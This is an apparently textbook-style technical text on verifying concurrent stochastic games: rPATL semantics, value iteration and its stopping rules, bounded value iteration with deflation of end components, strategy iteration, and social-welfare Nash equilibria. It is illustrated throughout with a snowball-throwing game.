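In rPATL, "at least q" requires a single strategy that achieves q. The checking algorithm of Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead compares q with the game's value, though there may be no strategy that achieves that value.

The two disagree on the formula

⟨⟨hider⟩⟩ P≥1 [F home]

in the hiding place of the snowball game. The value is 1, so the comparison makes the formula true. But the hiding place is not almost-sure, so by the definition the formula is false.

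The opposite error occurs with ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩ P<1 [F home]. This formula is true by definition, because the thrower's round-counting strategy keeps the probability below 1 against every hider. Comparing the value with 1 makes the formula false, because the value is not below 1.

For reachability goals, the bounds > and ≤ don't cause this problem, because the blocking player always has a strategy that attains the value. The bounds ≥ and < can cause it only when the value equals the threshold. This can happen at thresholds other than 1. If a fair coin first decides whether the snowball game starts or the hider loses, the value is 1/2 and again no strategy attains it.

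*Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) is an Oxford doctoral thesis on the methods behind PRISM-games 3.0. Optimal strategies may not exist for goals without a round limit, so Santos defines the logic relative to a tolerance ε chosen in advance. However, ε does not appear in the clause for "at least q". One repair would be to require, for every ε > 0, a strategy that achieves at least q − ε, a condition that holds exactly when the value is at least q.

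An engineer can usually avoid the problem by setting the threshold slightly below 1. With a threshold of 0.99, the formula is true under both the definition and the comparison, and the strategy of running with probability 0.01 meets the threshold.

### What the numerical phase does with the sets

For goals without a round limit, the numerical phase is value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the value of a matrix game built from its successors' estimates. Kwiatkowska and colleagues fix the states known to have value 0 or 1 at those values, so the program solves matrix games only for the remaining states. For probabilities, this step only saves time, because the iteration starts from 0 outside the target and would converge to the same values without this step.

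Graph analysis settles every state in a turn-based game without chance, because each state has value 0 or 1. When players choose simultaneously, a state's value can lie between 0 and 1 even without chance in the model. For example, a single round of matching pennies gives the player trying to reach the target a probability of 1/2.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the states fixed at 1 as those whose value is 1, which would be the limit-sure set. Santos's thesis gives a more exact account. For a query ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F φ], PRISM-games finds the states from which the opponents can surely avoid φ forever and fixes them at 0. It also finds the states from which C can reach φ almost surely and fixes them at 1. For Pmin=?, C and its opponents swap roles. The thesis lists no limit-sure computation.

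The hiding place in the snowball game is passed to the numerical phase, even though a graph algorithm could have settled it. Its estimate after n sweeps is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 slowly but never reaches it.

This choice has a useful side effect for formulas with the bound P≥1. States in the almost-sure set get exactly 1. Every other state has an estimate below 1 after any finite number of sweeps, because an estimate of 1 would mean that the coalition could reach the almost-sure set with probability 1 within that many rounds, which would make the state almost-sure too. Apart from rounding errors, the computed answer therefore matches the definition of rPATL, even where the comparison of exact values meant to implement that definition would give a different answer.

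The graph analysis is necessary to compute expected rewards correctly. Suppose each round in the hiding place uses one unit of energy, being wet uses none, and the hider wants to minimise the expected energy used before getting home. Starting from 0, value iteration would leave the wet state's value at 0, so getting hit would appear to let the hider finish without using more energy. A play that never reaches home has infinite reward by definition, so the program has to set the wet state's value to infinity before it starts iterating.

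With non-negative rewards, the expected reward is infinite from the states where the minimizing player cannot guarantee reaching the target with probability 1. If the player can guarantee this, they can also keep the expected number of rounds finite, and therefore the expected reward. Otherwise, the opponent can leave some chance that the play never reaches the target, which makes the expected reward infinite.

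Santos computes the states with infinite reward as those outside the coalition's own almost-sure set if the coalition minimises the reward, and as those outside its opponents' almost-sure set if it maximises the reward. The thesis uses a similar method for rewards that accumulate forever, where the minimising side has to ensure, with probability 1, that the play eventually stays in states that add no reward.

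Using the limit-sure set here would wrongly give the hiding place a finite value, because the hiding place is limit-sure even though no strategy of the hider keeps the expected energy finite. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the infinite states for a maximising coalition as those that satisfy ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P<1 [F φ]. This description is correct only if the formula is interpreted as defined. A program that checked it by comparing values with 1 would fail to classify the hiding place as infinite.

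## How does value iteration compute what a player can guarantee?

Value iteration computes the values of the states that graph analysis leaves unknown. For properties with a round limit, such as the robot query ⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩ Pmax=? [¬crash U≤10 goal₁], it starts from the last round and works backwards. Properties without a limit use the same calculation, repeated until the values converge.

### Properties with a round limit

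Let vₙ(s) be the value of state s when n rounds remain. For the formula φ₁ U≤k φ₂, v₀(s) is 1 if φ₂ holds in s and 0 otherwise, since nobody has a choice left to make. Now suppose the program knows vₙ₋₁ for every state. If the current round leads to s′, the coalition can guarantee vₙ₋₁(s′) from there, and its opponents can hold it to that number. The program can therefore put this number in place of the rest of the play, which turns the current round into a matrix game. The entry for actions a and b is

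Σₛ′ δ(s, a, b)(s′) · vₙ₋₁(s′),

and the value of the matrix game is vₙ(s). States where φ₂ holds keep the value 1, and states where neither φ₁ nor φ₂ holds keep the value 0, so neither kind needs a matrix game.

This method, backward induction, solves at most one matrix game per state in each round, so the robot query needs at most 100,000 matrix games on a model with 10,000 states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe the results as exact, which is true apart from rounding errors.

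The other properties with a round limit need only small changes. For X φ, there is a single round, and each entry is the probability that φ holds in the next state. For the instantaneous reward I=k, v₀(s) is the reward of state s and the entries have the same form as before. For the cumulative reward C≤k, v₀ is 0 everywhere and each entry also includes the reward collected in the current round:

r(s) + r(s, a, b) + Σₛ′ δ(s, a, b)(s′) · vₙ₋₁(s′).

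Suppose that in the snowball game with slipping, each round that starts in the hiding place adds 1 to the reward. The hider wants to keep the expected total low and doesn't mind getting wet. If v is the value of the hiding place with one round fewer to go, the matrix is

| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **run** | 1 | 1 + v/3 |
| **hide** | 1 | 1 + v |

Running is never worse than hiding here, and waiting is never worse for the thrower than throwing, so neither player has to randomise. The value is 1 for one round, 4/3 for two rounds and 13/9 for three.

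With the usual goal of getting home, the hider has to randomise, and the best probabilities depend on how many rounds are left. With one round left, the rows of the matrix are (0, 1/3) for run and (1, 0) for hide. Its value is 1/4, and the hider should run with probability 3/4. With two rounds left, the rows are (0, 5/12) and (1, 1/4). The value is 5/14, or about 0.357, and the hider should run with probability 9/14. A hider who uses the same probability in both rounds can guarantee only about 0.342.

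### Removing the limit

For a goal without a round limit, the program uses value iteration, computing v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on until the numbers hardly change. Each new set of estimates takes one sweep over the states.

The estimates never fall from one sweep to the next, because an extra round can't hurt the player who wants to reach the target. They also never exceed 1, so they approach a limit, v\*. This limit cannot be larger than the true value, because a strategy that reaches the target within n rounds with some probability does at least as well when there is no deadline.

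The limit v\* also cannot be smaller than the probability that the reaching player can guarantee. If the program builds the matrix game at s from the numbers v\*, that game's value is v\*(s). If the blocking player uses an optimal column mixture of this matrix game in every state, the expected value of v\* at the current state cannot rise from one round to the next, whatever the reaching player does. Since v\* is 1 at the target, the probability of having reached the target from s after any number of rounds is at most v\*(s).

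This argument works for any non-negative solution of the equations that equals 1 at the target, so the true value is the smallest such solution. For the same reason, the blocking player always has an optimal memoryless strategy, which is to play the column mixtures computed from the true values.

The limit may be irrational even if all probabilities in the model are rational. *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration* (2010) gives this as the reason for computing approximations. For example, the limit is irrational in the snowball game without slipping if a player who hides while the thrower waits is discovered, and loses, with probability 1/2. The rows are then (0, 1) for run and (1, v/2) for hide, which gives v = 1/(2 − v/2). The only solution between 0 and 1 is 2 − √2, about 0.586.

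In practice, the program keeps a state's value fixed if graph analysis has already shown it to be 0 or 1, and updates the values of the other states. It stops when the largest relative change from one sweep to the next is small enough. This test does not bound the error, but *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) still uses it.

### The snowball game with slipping

In the snowball game with slipping, only the hiding place needs a matrix game. While its estimate L is below 1/2, the formula found earlier for the value of that matrix game gives the update

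L → (1 + L)/(4 − 2L).

Starting from 0, the estimates are as follows.

| Sweeps | Estimate | Distance from 1/2 | Probability of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.087 | 0.587 |
| 4 | 0.445 | 0.055 | 0.555 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.035 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.004 | 0.504 |

The last column is the hider's optimal mixture in the matrix game of that sweep.

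Subtracting the new estimate from 1/2 shows that each sweep divides the error by 2 − L. The error therefore halves in the first sweep, and later sweeps multiply it by a factor that approaches 2/3. After n sweeps it is exactly

1/(4 · (3/2)ⁿ − 2).

Getting the error below 0.01 takes 8 sweeps, and getting it below one in a million takes 31. Without slipping, the error after n sweeps is 1/(n + 1), so reducing it to 0.01 takes 99 sweeps.

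The estimates stay below 1/2, but the hider can guarantee exactly 1/2 by running with probability 1/4 in every round. The hider eventually leaves the hiding place with probability 1, because each round has at least a 1/6 chance of ending the stand-off. If it ends with a throw, the hider wins with probability 3/4, the probability of having hidden in that round. If it ends while the thrower is waiting, the hider must have run, and getting home and falling are equally likely, so the hider wins with probability 1/2. The overall probability is a weighted average of 3/4 and 1/2, so it is at least 1/2 even if the thrower adapts to everything so far. A thrower who always waits limits the hider's probability of winning to 1/2, so no strategy guarantees more.

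Grobelna and colleagues correctly give this game a value of 1/2, but they are wrong to state that the hider can guarantee only 1/2 − ε, by the same argument as in the game without slipping. Without slipping, running with probability p guarantees the hider 1 − p, which approaches the value of 1 only as p approaches 0. With slipping, it guarantees the smaller of 1 − p and 1/2, so every p above 0 and up to 1/2 is optimal.

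The formula ⟨⟨hider⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F home] is therefore true in the hiding place. A program that compares the estimate with 0.5 would report the formula as false however many sweeps it ran, at least in exact arithmetic. The user can avoid the problem by lowering the threshold slightly, for example to 0.499.

### Expected reward until a target

To compute the expected reward collected before reaching φ, the program first removes all transitions out of the target states, so that play stops there. It then sets aside the states that the graph analysis found to have infinite reward. The remaining states all have finite values, but value iteration from 0 can still give the wrong answer if play can follow a cycle without collecting any reward.

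Suppose the thrower has left and the hider wants to get home using as little energy as possible. Hiding uses none, running to the garden gate uses 5 units, and walking from the gate to the house uses none. The value of the hiding place is 5, because a hider who stays there forever never gets home and so has infinite reward. However, the equation for the hiding place is v = min(v, 5), which every number up to 5 solves, so value iteration starts at 0 and stays there.

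When rewards are non-negative, the correct solution is the largest finite one. Suppose w is any finite solution, and the player who wants a high reward uses the optimal mixture for w in every state. The expected sum of the reward collected so far and w at the current state then never falls below its starting value. If play reaches the target with probability 1, w ends at 0, so the expected reward is at least the starting value of w. If play has some chance of never reaching the target, the expected reward is infinite. The true value is therefore at least w in both cases, and it is the largest finite solution because it is itself a solution.

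Chen et al. introduced a method for finding this solution in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), which deals with turn-based games, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues use it for concurrent games. It has two passes:

1. Replace every zero reward by a small positive number γ and run value iteration from 0. Cycles now cost something, so staying in one forever no longer looks free. The results are upper bounds on the true values.
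2. Restore the original rewards and run value iteration again, starting from these upper bounds. The estimates now fall towards the largest finite solution.

In the example with γ = 1, the first pass gives the gate a value of 1. The estimate for the hiding place rises by 1 per sweep until it reaches 6, the cost of running to the gate and walking home. The second pass lowers the gate's value to 0 in its first sweep and the hiding place's value to 5 in its second. With γ = 0.01, the first pass gives a much closer upper bound of 5.01, but takes 501 sweeps. A larger γ can therefore speed up the first pass, but may slow down the second because it starts further from the true values.

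For MDPs, another solution is to remove the sets of states where play can stay forever without collecting a reward. According to Chen et al., this cannot be adapted efficiently to stochastic games.

Negative rewards cause a different problem because they can make the values oscillate forever. Suppose two states lead to each other, with a reward of −1 for leaving the first and +1 for leaving the second. Starting from 0, the first sweep gives −1 and 1, the second gives 0 and 0, and the pattern then repeats. The total reward along the play also alternates, so it has no limit to compute. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a counterexample with the same pattern, in which one state's value oscillates between 0 and −1 and another's between 0 and 1.

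They therefore restrict where negative rewards may appear. If a state or one of its actions has a negative reward, then whatever strategies the players use, play from that state must reach, with probability 1, either a target state or a state that play never leaves and where all rewards are zero. Graph algorithms can check this condition in advance. The authors report that it did not limit them in their case studies, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* keeps it. The earlier work on turn-based games didn't need this condition because it allowed only non-negative rewards.

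### Reading off a strategy

The linear program for a matrix game gives the row player's optimal mixture as well as the game's value, so a model checker can build a strategy while it computes the values. The dual program gives the column player's optimal mixture, which the model checker can use to build the opponents' strategy.

For a property with a round limit, the program has to store a mixture for every state and every number of remaining rounds. The strategy then needs enough memory to count rounds, as in the two-round snowball game, where the hider runs with probability 9/14 in the first round and 3/4 in the second. For a property without a limit, Kwiatkowska and colleagues keep only the mixtures from the final sweep, which form a memoryless strategy. Both kinds of strategy generally have to be randomised because they are built from the mixtures in the matrix games.

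A memoryless strategy can look like a detailed plan if the state contains enough information. Kwiatkowska and colleagues synthesised a strategy for an investor who has three months to buy shares, while a rival also invests and the market can bar either of them. The investor buys in the first month with probability 0.494949. In the second month, the investor buys for certain if the rival has cashed in. If the rival has not, the investor buys with probability 0.964912 if the shares went up and 0.954023 if they went down. An investor who is still waiting in the third month buys for certain. The strategy guarantees an expected profit of about 4.33.

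In the snowball game with slipping, the final sweep gives a good strategy. After ten sweeps, the hider runs with probability 0.504, which guarantees 0.496, equal to the estimate. Without slipping, the estimate after 99 sweeps is 0.99, and the hider runs with probability 0.01, which guarantees 0.99.

Choosing the moves that look best under the computed values doesn't always give an optimal strategy. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) gives an example with a single decision maker. In one state, the player can either take a gamble that reaches the target with probability 1/2, or move to a second state that leads straight back. After three sweeps of value iteration, both states have their correct value of 1/2, so moving to the second state looks as good as taking the gamble. A program that picks this move produces a strategy that alternates between the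 two states forever and reaches the target with probability 0.

The player can keep the guarantee by using the mixtures from all the sweeps in reverse order, starting with the last. With n sweeps, this reaches the target within n rounds with at least the computed probability, but the player has to count rounds. The paper calls a strategy proper if, whatever the opponent does, play eventually reaches, with probability 1, either the target or a state with value 0. If the memoryless strategy from the last sweep is proper, it also guarantees at least the estimates from which the program computed it.

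A program can test this condition by fixing the strategy, which leaves an MDP for the opponent, and checking whether the opponent can keep play among the undecided states forever. In the snowball game, a hider's strategy is proper if it always runs with positive probability. Always hiding is not proper, yet hiding would be an optimal choice in the matrix game if the estimate in the game with slipping were exactly 1/2. The matrix rows would then be (0, 1/2) for run and (1, 1/2) for hide.

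The paper also shows that choosing uniformly at random among all available actions is always proper, and uses this strategy to start strategy improvement, an alternative to value iteration. This method computes what the current strategy guarantees, then changes the action probabilities in states where better ones exist. In the snowball game with slipping, the uniform strategy runs with probability 1/2, which is already optimal.

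### Solving the matrix games

LPsolve, the solver in PRISM-games, uses the revised simplex method, which moves between corner points of the set of feasible mixtures, and branch and bound. Kwiatkowska and colleagues reduce the number of calls to the solver by first removing dominated actions. An action is dominated if the same player has another action that is at least as good for them against every action of the opponent.

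Removing such an action doesn't change the value of the matrix game, but it may make another action dominated. Repeated removals sometimes leave only one entry, which is the value, so no linear program is needed. In the cumulative reward example above, removing hiding for the hider and throwing for the thrower leaves 1 + v/3.

Removing a dominated action doesn't change the value, but it can change the strategy that the program returns. In the snowball game with slipping, neither of the hider's actions is dominated while the estimate is below 1/2. If rounding brought the estimate to exactly 1/2, hiding would dominate running. The program would then remove running and return the strategy of always hiding, which never gets the hider home if the thrower always waits.

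## When can the iteration stop, and how far can the answer be trusted?

For a goal without a round limit, value iteration could go on forever, so a program needs a rule for stopping it. The usual rule is the difference test from the previous section, where the program stops when the relative change in every estimate from one sweep to the next is within a chosen tolerance.

### A small change can hide a large error

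In the snowball game without slipping, the estimate for the hiding place after k sweeps is k/(k + 1), which leaves an error of 1/(k + 1). The relative change in the latest sweep is much smaller, at 1/k².

| Sweeps | Estimate | Relative change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 |

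With a tolerance of one in a million, the program stops after about 1,000 sweeps. The error is then about 0.001, a thousand times the tolerance.

The error can be larger in other models, even those without players. Suppose a process succeeds with probability one in a million in each round, fails with the same probability, and otherwise repeats the round. Its probability of eventually succeeding is 1/2. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 0.000001, so if iteration stops when the absolute change is at most one in a million, it stops there and returns 0.000001. If it uses the relative change with the same tolerance, it runs for about 550,000 sweeps and returns about 1/3. Smaller chances of success and failure make both answers worse, and Grobelna and colleagues note that stopping when the difference between sweeps is small can leave an arbitrarily large error.

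The same relative tolerance works well in the snowball game with slipping, where the program stops after 31 sweeps with an error below one in a million. But in all these cases, the user gets the same message that the iteration has converged.

Apart from rounding, every estimate is a lower bound on the value, because it is a probability that the reaching player can guarantee. If the estimate is 0.95, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal] is true no matter how early the program stopped.

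Formulas that put an upper limit on a probability have no such protection. In the game without slipping, ⟨⟨thrower⟩⟩ P≤0.9995 [F home] is false because the value is 1, but a program that stops at 0.999 reports it as true. Safety requirements often have this form, for example that a vehicle can keep the probability of a crash at or below 0.01, so stopping too early can make a safety requirement look achievable when it isn't.

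### The trap in reading off a strategy

After k sweeps of the game without slipping, the hider's optimal mixture runs with probability 1/(k + 1) and guarantees k/(k + 1), so each sweep improves the strategy a little. Using the exact value instead gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) for run and (1, 1) for hide, where the only optimal choice is always to hide. This strategy guarantees nothing, because the thrower can wait forever.

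A program could make this mistake if it used graph analysis to find that the hiding place is limit-sure, set its value to 1, and then took a strategy from the matrix game. To avoid this, it would have to use the strategy from the graph analysis, in which the player runs with a small positive probability.

The blocking player doesn't have this problem, because the column mixtures computed from the true values are always optimal. But mixtures computed from close approximations may not be good enough, as an example below shows.

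### Why an upper bound gets stuck

The program can measure the error by also computing an upper bound. It starts this bound at 1 in every state except those with value 0, and applies the same updates as before. The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the program can stop when they are close.

This fails in the snowball game with slipping. If the upper bound U for the hiding place is 1, the matrix has the rows (0, 2/3) for run and (1, 1) for hide. Its value is 1, so U never changes, while the lower bound approaches 1/2. The update leaves every number from 1/2 to 1 unchanged, so each is a fixed point. Iteration from below converges to the smallest fixed point, which is the true value, and iteration from above converges to the largest.

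The cause is an end component, a set of states in which play can stay forever if the players cooperate. The hiding place is an end component by itself, because play stays there if one player hides and the other waits. Its upper bound of 1 depends only on the possibility of still being there next round, when the bound is also 1.

*Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler case, in which two states lead only to each other. Assigning the same number to both states always gives a fixed point. Graph analysis handles this case because both states have value 0, but it can't handle the hiding place, which has a way out.

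Grobelna and colleagues prove that the simple upper bound converges to the value if the only end components lie among the target states and the states with value 0. If the limit were too high somewhere, the set of states where the excess is largest would contain no end component, so at least one of these states would have some chance of leading outside the set, whichever actions the players choose. The excess at that state is at most the average excess over its possible successors. Some of those successors have a smaller excess, so the average is below the maximum, which contradicts the state having the largest excess.

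Some end components do not prevent the upper bound from converging to the true value. Suppose throwing has the opposite effect in the game with slipping, so that a player who runs during a throw gets home and a player who hides during one gets wet. The hiding place is still an end component, but the hider now has to run with positive probability to do well in the matrix game. The upper bound falls from 1 to 3/4 in the first sweep and approaches the true value, 1/2.

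Another idea is to fix the thrower's mixture from the latest sweep of the lower bound and compute the hider's best reply. This gives a valid upper bound because the thrower can play that strategy. In the original game with slipping, the mixture throws with probability (1 − 2L)/(4 − 2L), which is positive as long as L is below 1/2. In the tenth sweep it is about 0.004. A hider who always hides will therefore eventually face a throw, with probability 1, and get home, so the upper bound is 1 after any number of sweeps. The mixtures approach the thrower's optimal strategy, which is never to throw, but do not reach it.

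### Two stopping rules that failed

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger published the first stopping rule for concurrent games in 2009. They later found a mistake that they could not repair, and gave a counterexample in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*. Grobelna and colleagues revisit the counterexample. One of its states has the value 0.6, but the 2009 algorithm lowers that state's upper bound to 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Because this bound is below the true value, the program could report a wrong answer as certain.

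Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar made the next attempt in *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019), adapting a method for turn-based games that lowers the upper bounds in an end component to the best value available on leaving it. According to Grobelna and colleagues, the rule fails to converge in games with end components because it defines leaving in terms of single actions, when players may need to mix actions. In their counterexample, the rule computes a best exit of 1 for a state whose value is 0.2, so the bound there never falls.

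Křetínský co-wrote both the 2019 paper and the 2025 paper that refutes it. Mixtures are hard to handle because there may be no best way to leave. In the snowball game, the hider leaves the hiding place by running with probability ε > 0, and does better in the matrix game the smaller ε is. But in the limit, as ε goes to 0, the hider always hides and so never leaves.

### Bounded value iteration

The algorithm of Grobelna and colleagues keeps both bounds and adds a step, called deflating, that lowers upper bounds when they depend on staying in an end component. It works as follows:

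1. Find the states with value 0. Set the lower bound L to 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. Set the upper bound U to 0 in the states with value 0 and 1 elsewhere.
2. Find the largest end components. Standard algorithms for MDPs do this if the program treats the two players as one.
3. In each sweep, update both bounds by solving the matrix games, then deflate U in each end component.
4. Stop when U − L is below the tolerance in every state.

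The deflating step uses definitions that depend on a set X of states and the current upper bounds. A mixture for the reaching player is leaving if it has some chance of taking the play out of X in the current round, whatever the opponent does. A mixture is hazardous if it is optimal in the matrix game, is not leaving, and is better than every leaving mixture. In the snowball game, always hiding is hazardous when U is 1, because it guarantees 1 in the matrix game, whereas running with probability ε guarantees only 1 − ε.

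An end component is bloated if every state in it has a hazardous mixture. If the simple upper bound converges to a limit that is too high, some end component is bloated at that limit.

A mixture of the blocking player is trapping if it is optimal in the matrix game and keeps the play in X against every hazardous mixture. In the snowball game, this means always waiting.

To compute the exit value of each state in a bloated end component, the program removes the rows that hazardous mixtures use, keeps only the columns that trapping mixtures use, and takes the value of the remaining matrix game. If the reaching player has no way out against a trapping mixture, the exit value is 0. If there is no trapping mixture, the exit value is the value of the full matrix game. The largest exit value in the component is called the best exit value, and the program lowers any upper bound above it to that number.

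This is safe because the blocking player can keep the play inside the component until the reaching player takes one of the exits. Staying inside forever never reaches the target, so no state in the component can have a higher value than the best exit.

In the snowball game with slipping, the only remaining entry is the one for running while the thrower waits, which equals (1 + U)/3. The upper bound U therefore falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 5/9, and each sweep reduces its distance from 1/2 by two thirds.

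| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.556 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.519 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.465 | 0.502 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The gap between the two bounds falls below 0.01 after 9 sweeps and below one in a million after 31. The program can also report their midpoint, which is off by at most half the gap.

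Without slipping, the upper bound is 1 from the start, which is correct, and the gap after k sweeps is 1/(k + 1). The algorithm needs a million sweeps to bring the gap down to one in a million. The algorithm prevents the program from stopping after 1,000 sweeps, but it doesn't make the lower bound rise any faster.

In larger end components, one deflation may not be enough. Suppose the reaching player can leave state A for an outcome worth 0.9 or move to state B. In B, the reaching player can leave for an outcome worth 0.4 or ask to return to A, but the blocking player can refuse and keep the play in B. The true value of A is 0.9, and the true value of B is 0.4 because the blocking player will always refuse.

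The program first deflates both states to 0.9, the best exit value. It then sets aside A, which has the best exit, and looks for end components in what remains. B is an end component by itself with an exit value of 0.4, so the program lowers B's bound to 0.4. In general, it repeats this until no bloated end components are left, which separates states where a good exit can be forced from states where it can't.

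### Does the algorithm always stop?

Grobelna and colleagues state as a theorem that the lower bounds never fall, the upper bounds never rise, the true value always lies between them, and the algorithm stops for every positive tolerance. The last claim is false for the following game, which has one undecided state. The numbers are the probabilities that the player gets home, and the player loses otherwise.

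| | throw | wait |
|---|---|---|
| **run** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **hide** | 0.5 | the same state again |

The value is 0.2, because a hider who always runs gets home with probability at least 0.2, and a thrower who always waits keeps that probability to at most 0.2. The lower bound is 0.2 after the first sweep.

The upper bound goes from 1 to 0.667, 0.577, 0.540 and 0.521, and approaches 0.5 without reaching it. While the bound is above 0.5, the hider's only optimal mixed strategy in the matrix game gives running a positive probability. Because that strategy is leaving, the algorithm finds no bloated end component and never deflates, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds stays above 0.3.

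If the bound were exactly 0.5, always hiding would be optimal and hazardous, and deflating would lower the bound to 0.2. The proof assumes that deflating is continuous, meaning that its effect at the limit equals the limit of its effects on the successive bounds. In this game, the set of hazardous mixtures changes at the limit, so the assumption fails.

The problem affects only termination. The upper bounds remain valid, so if the algorithm stops, its answer is correct. In this example, it would be enough to deflate as soon as the strategy of always hiding came within a small tolerance of optimal.

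Grobelna and colleagues left an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work, and no published implementation seems to exist as of late 2026. The algorithm covers only reachability and safety, not expected rewards. Recent tools still use simpler stopping rules. In their work on teams without shared randomness, Brice and colleagues stop iterating when the values stabilise and correctly describe the results as lower bounds.

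A program can also guarantee the error without an upper bound from value iteration. It uses an exact decision procedure to check whether the value is at least 1/2, then at least 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on. Twenty checks narrow the value to an interval about one millionth wide. Grobelna and colleagues consider this impractical because each check requires a procedure for deciding statements about real numbers, and these are very slow.

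### Why turn-based games are easier

In an MDP, a single decision maker can move between any two states of an end component, so all its states have the same value. Programs can merge them into one state before iterating, which removes the problem. In a turn-based game, the blocking player may be able to keep the play from reaching the best exit, so the states can have different values. Programs split the component into parts whose states have equal values and deflate each part separately. The best exit from a part is the reaching player's best single action that leaves it, so the player doesn't need to mix actions.

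The method of Phalakarn and colleagues for turn-based games does not need to find end components. In each sweep, the program keeps only the blocking player's best actions under the current lower bounds, which leaves an MDP. It then turns the MDP into a weighted graph, with edge weights derived from the upper bounds. The width of a path is its smallest edge weight, and a state's new upper bound is the width of the widest path from it to the target. Going round a cycle never makes a path wider, so staying in an end component can't keep a bound high. In their experiments, the method was at least about as fast as earlier algorithms that had to find end components, and sometimes dozens of times faster.

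Restricting the blocking player works there because that player has only finitely many actions and doesn't need to randomise. In a concurrent game, the best mixture can change in every sweep. The thrower's mixtures in the snowball game get closer to always waiting, but each gives an upper bound of 1.

Later work on turn-based games handles more complicated goals. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) presents the first bounded value iteration for parity goals. Each state has a number, and one player wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often in a play is even. The value may be neither the smallest nor the largest fixed point of the update, so the lower bound, like the upper one, can fail to converge to it. In every sweep, the algorithm uses graph analysis to find end components in which one player would win by staying, then corrects the bounds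 using the other player's best exit.

### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration is another name for strategy improvement, the alternative to value iteration from the previous section. For the reaching player, the full procedure is:

1. Start with a strategy that always has a chance of making progress, such as choosing uniformly at random.
2. Keep the strategy fixed and solve the opponent's MDP to find what the strategy guarantees in each state.
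3. Solve the matrix games built from these guarantees. Wherever a matrix game has a higher value than the current guarantee, switch to its optimal mixture.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state improves.

In the snowball game without slipping, the player runs with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in the first three strategies, which guarantee 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. These are the same numbers as in value iteration, so the method is no faster here. It also never finishes, because no strategy attains the value of 1.

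With slipping, the first strategy is already optimal, and the matrix game built from its guarantee of 1/2 also has the value 1/2, so strategy iteration stops immediately. The answer is exact because the guarantees form a fixed point, no fixed point is below the true value, and no strategy can guarantee more than the true value. The result is therefore correct whenever strategy iteration stops by itself, but if the user has to interrupt it, the result is only a lower bound, as with value iteration.

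Applying the same method to the blocking player would give upper bounds, but it can get stuck. Suppose the thrower in the game with slipping starts by throwing with probability 1/2. The hider's best reply is to hide until the throw comes, which wins with probability 1. The matrix game built from this number has the rows (0, 2/3) for run and (1, 1) for hide. Hiding earns 1 whatever the thrower does, so the method cannot improve the thrower's strategy and stops at 1. Eisentraut and colleagues also proposed a version of strategy iteration for the blocking player, aiming to bound the value from both sides.

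Each round of strategy iteration also takes more computation than a sweep of value iteration because it solves a whole MDP. Phalakarn and Hasuo cite an earlier experiment on turn-based parity games in which solving MDPs took more than half the running time.

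## What if the players' goals are not opposed?

The methods so far assume that a coalition's opponents only want it to fail. If two robots each want to reach their own corner of a room, treating them as opponents gives needlessly pessimistic answers. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) therefore extended rPATL with formulas about Nash equilibria between two coalitions.

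### Nash equilibria and the stag hunt

A profile consists of one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by changing only their own strategy.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a stag hunt with three hunters, two of whom form a coalition. Cooperating earns a high payoff if everyone does it, but a player who cooperates without the others gets nothing. Player 1 picks a row and the coalition picks a column, and the subscripts show how many hunters cooperate. Each entry lists player 1's payoff and then the coalition's, which makes this a bimatrix game.

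| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₀** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **a₁** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

The game has three equilibria:

- Nobody cooperates, and the payoffs are (2, 4).
- Player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9, and the coalition plays b₂ with probability 1/3 and b₀ otherwise. The expected payoffs are again (2, 4).
- Everybody cooperates, and the payoffs are (6, 9).

In the first equilibrium, everyone would gain if all three hunters cooperated, but the definition only covers changes by one player at a time. A zero-sum analysis would also give 2 for player 1 and 4 for the coalition, because neither side can guarantee more if the other refuses to cooperate.

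A matrix game has a single value, but the equilibria of a bimatrix game can have different payoffs, so a model checker needs a rule for choosing one. Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose a social welfare Nash equilibrium, which is one with the largest sum of payoffs. Here it is the third equilibrium, with a sum of 15. Several equilibria may tie for the largest sum, but a query for that sum still has one answer. Real players may still fail to coordinate on the best equilibrium. For example, player 1 does better by not cooperating if the coalition plays b₂ with probability below 1/3 and b₀ the rest of the time.

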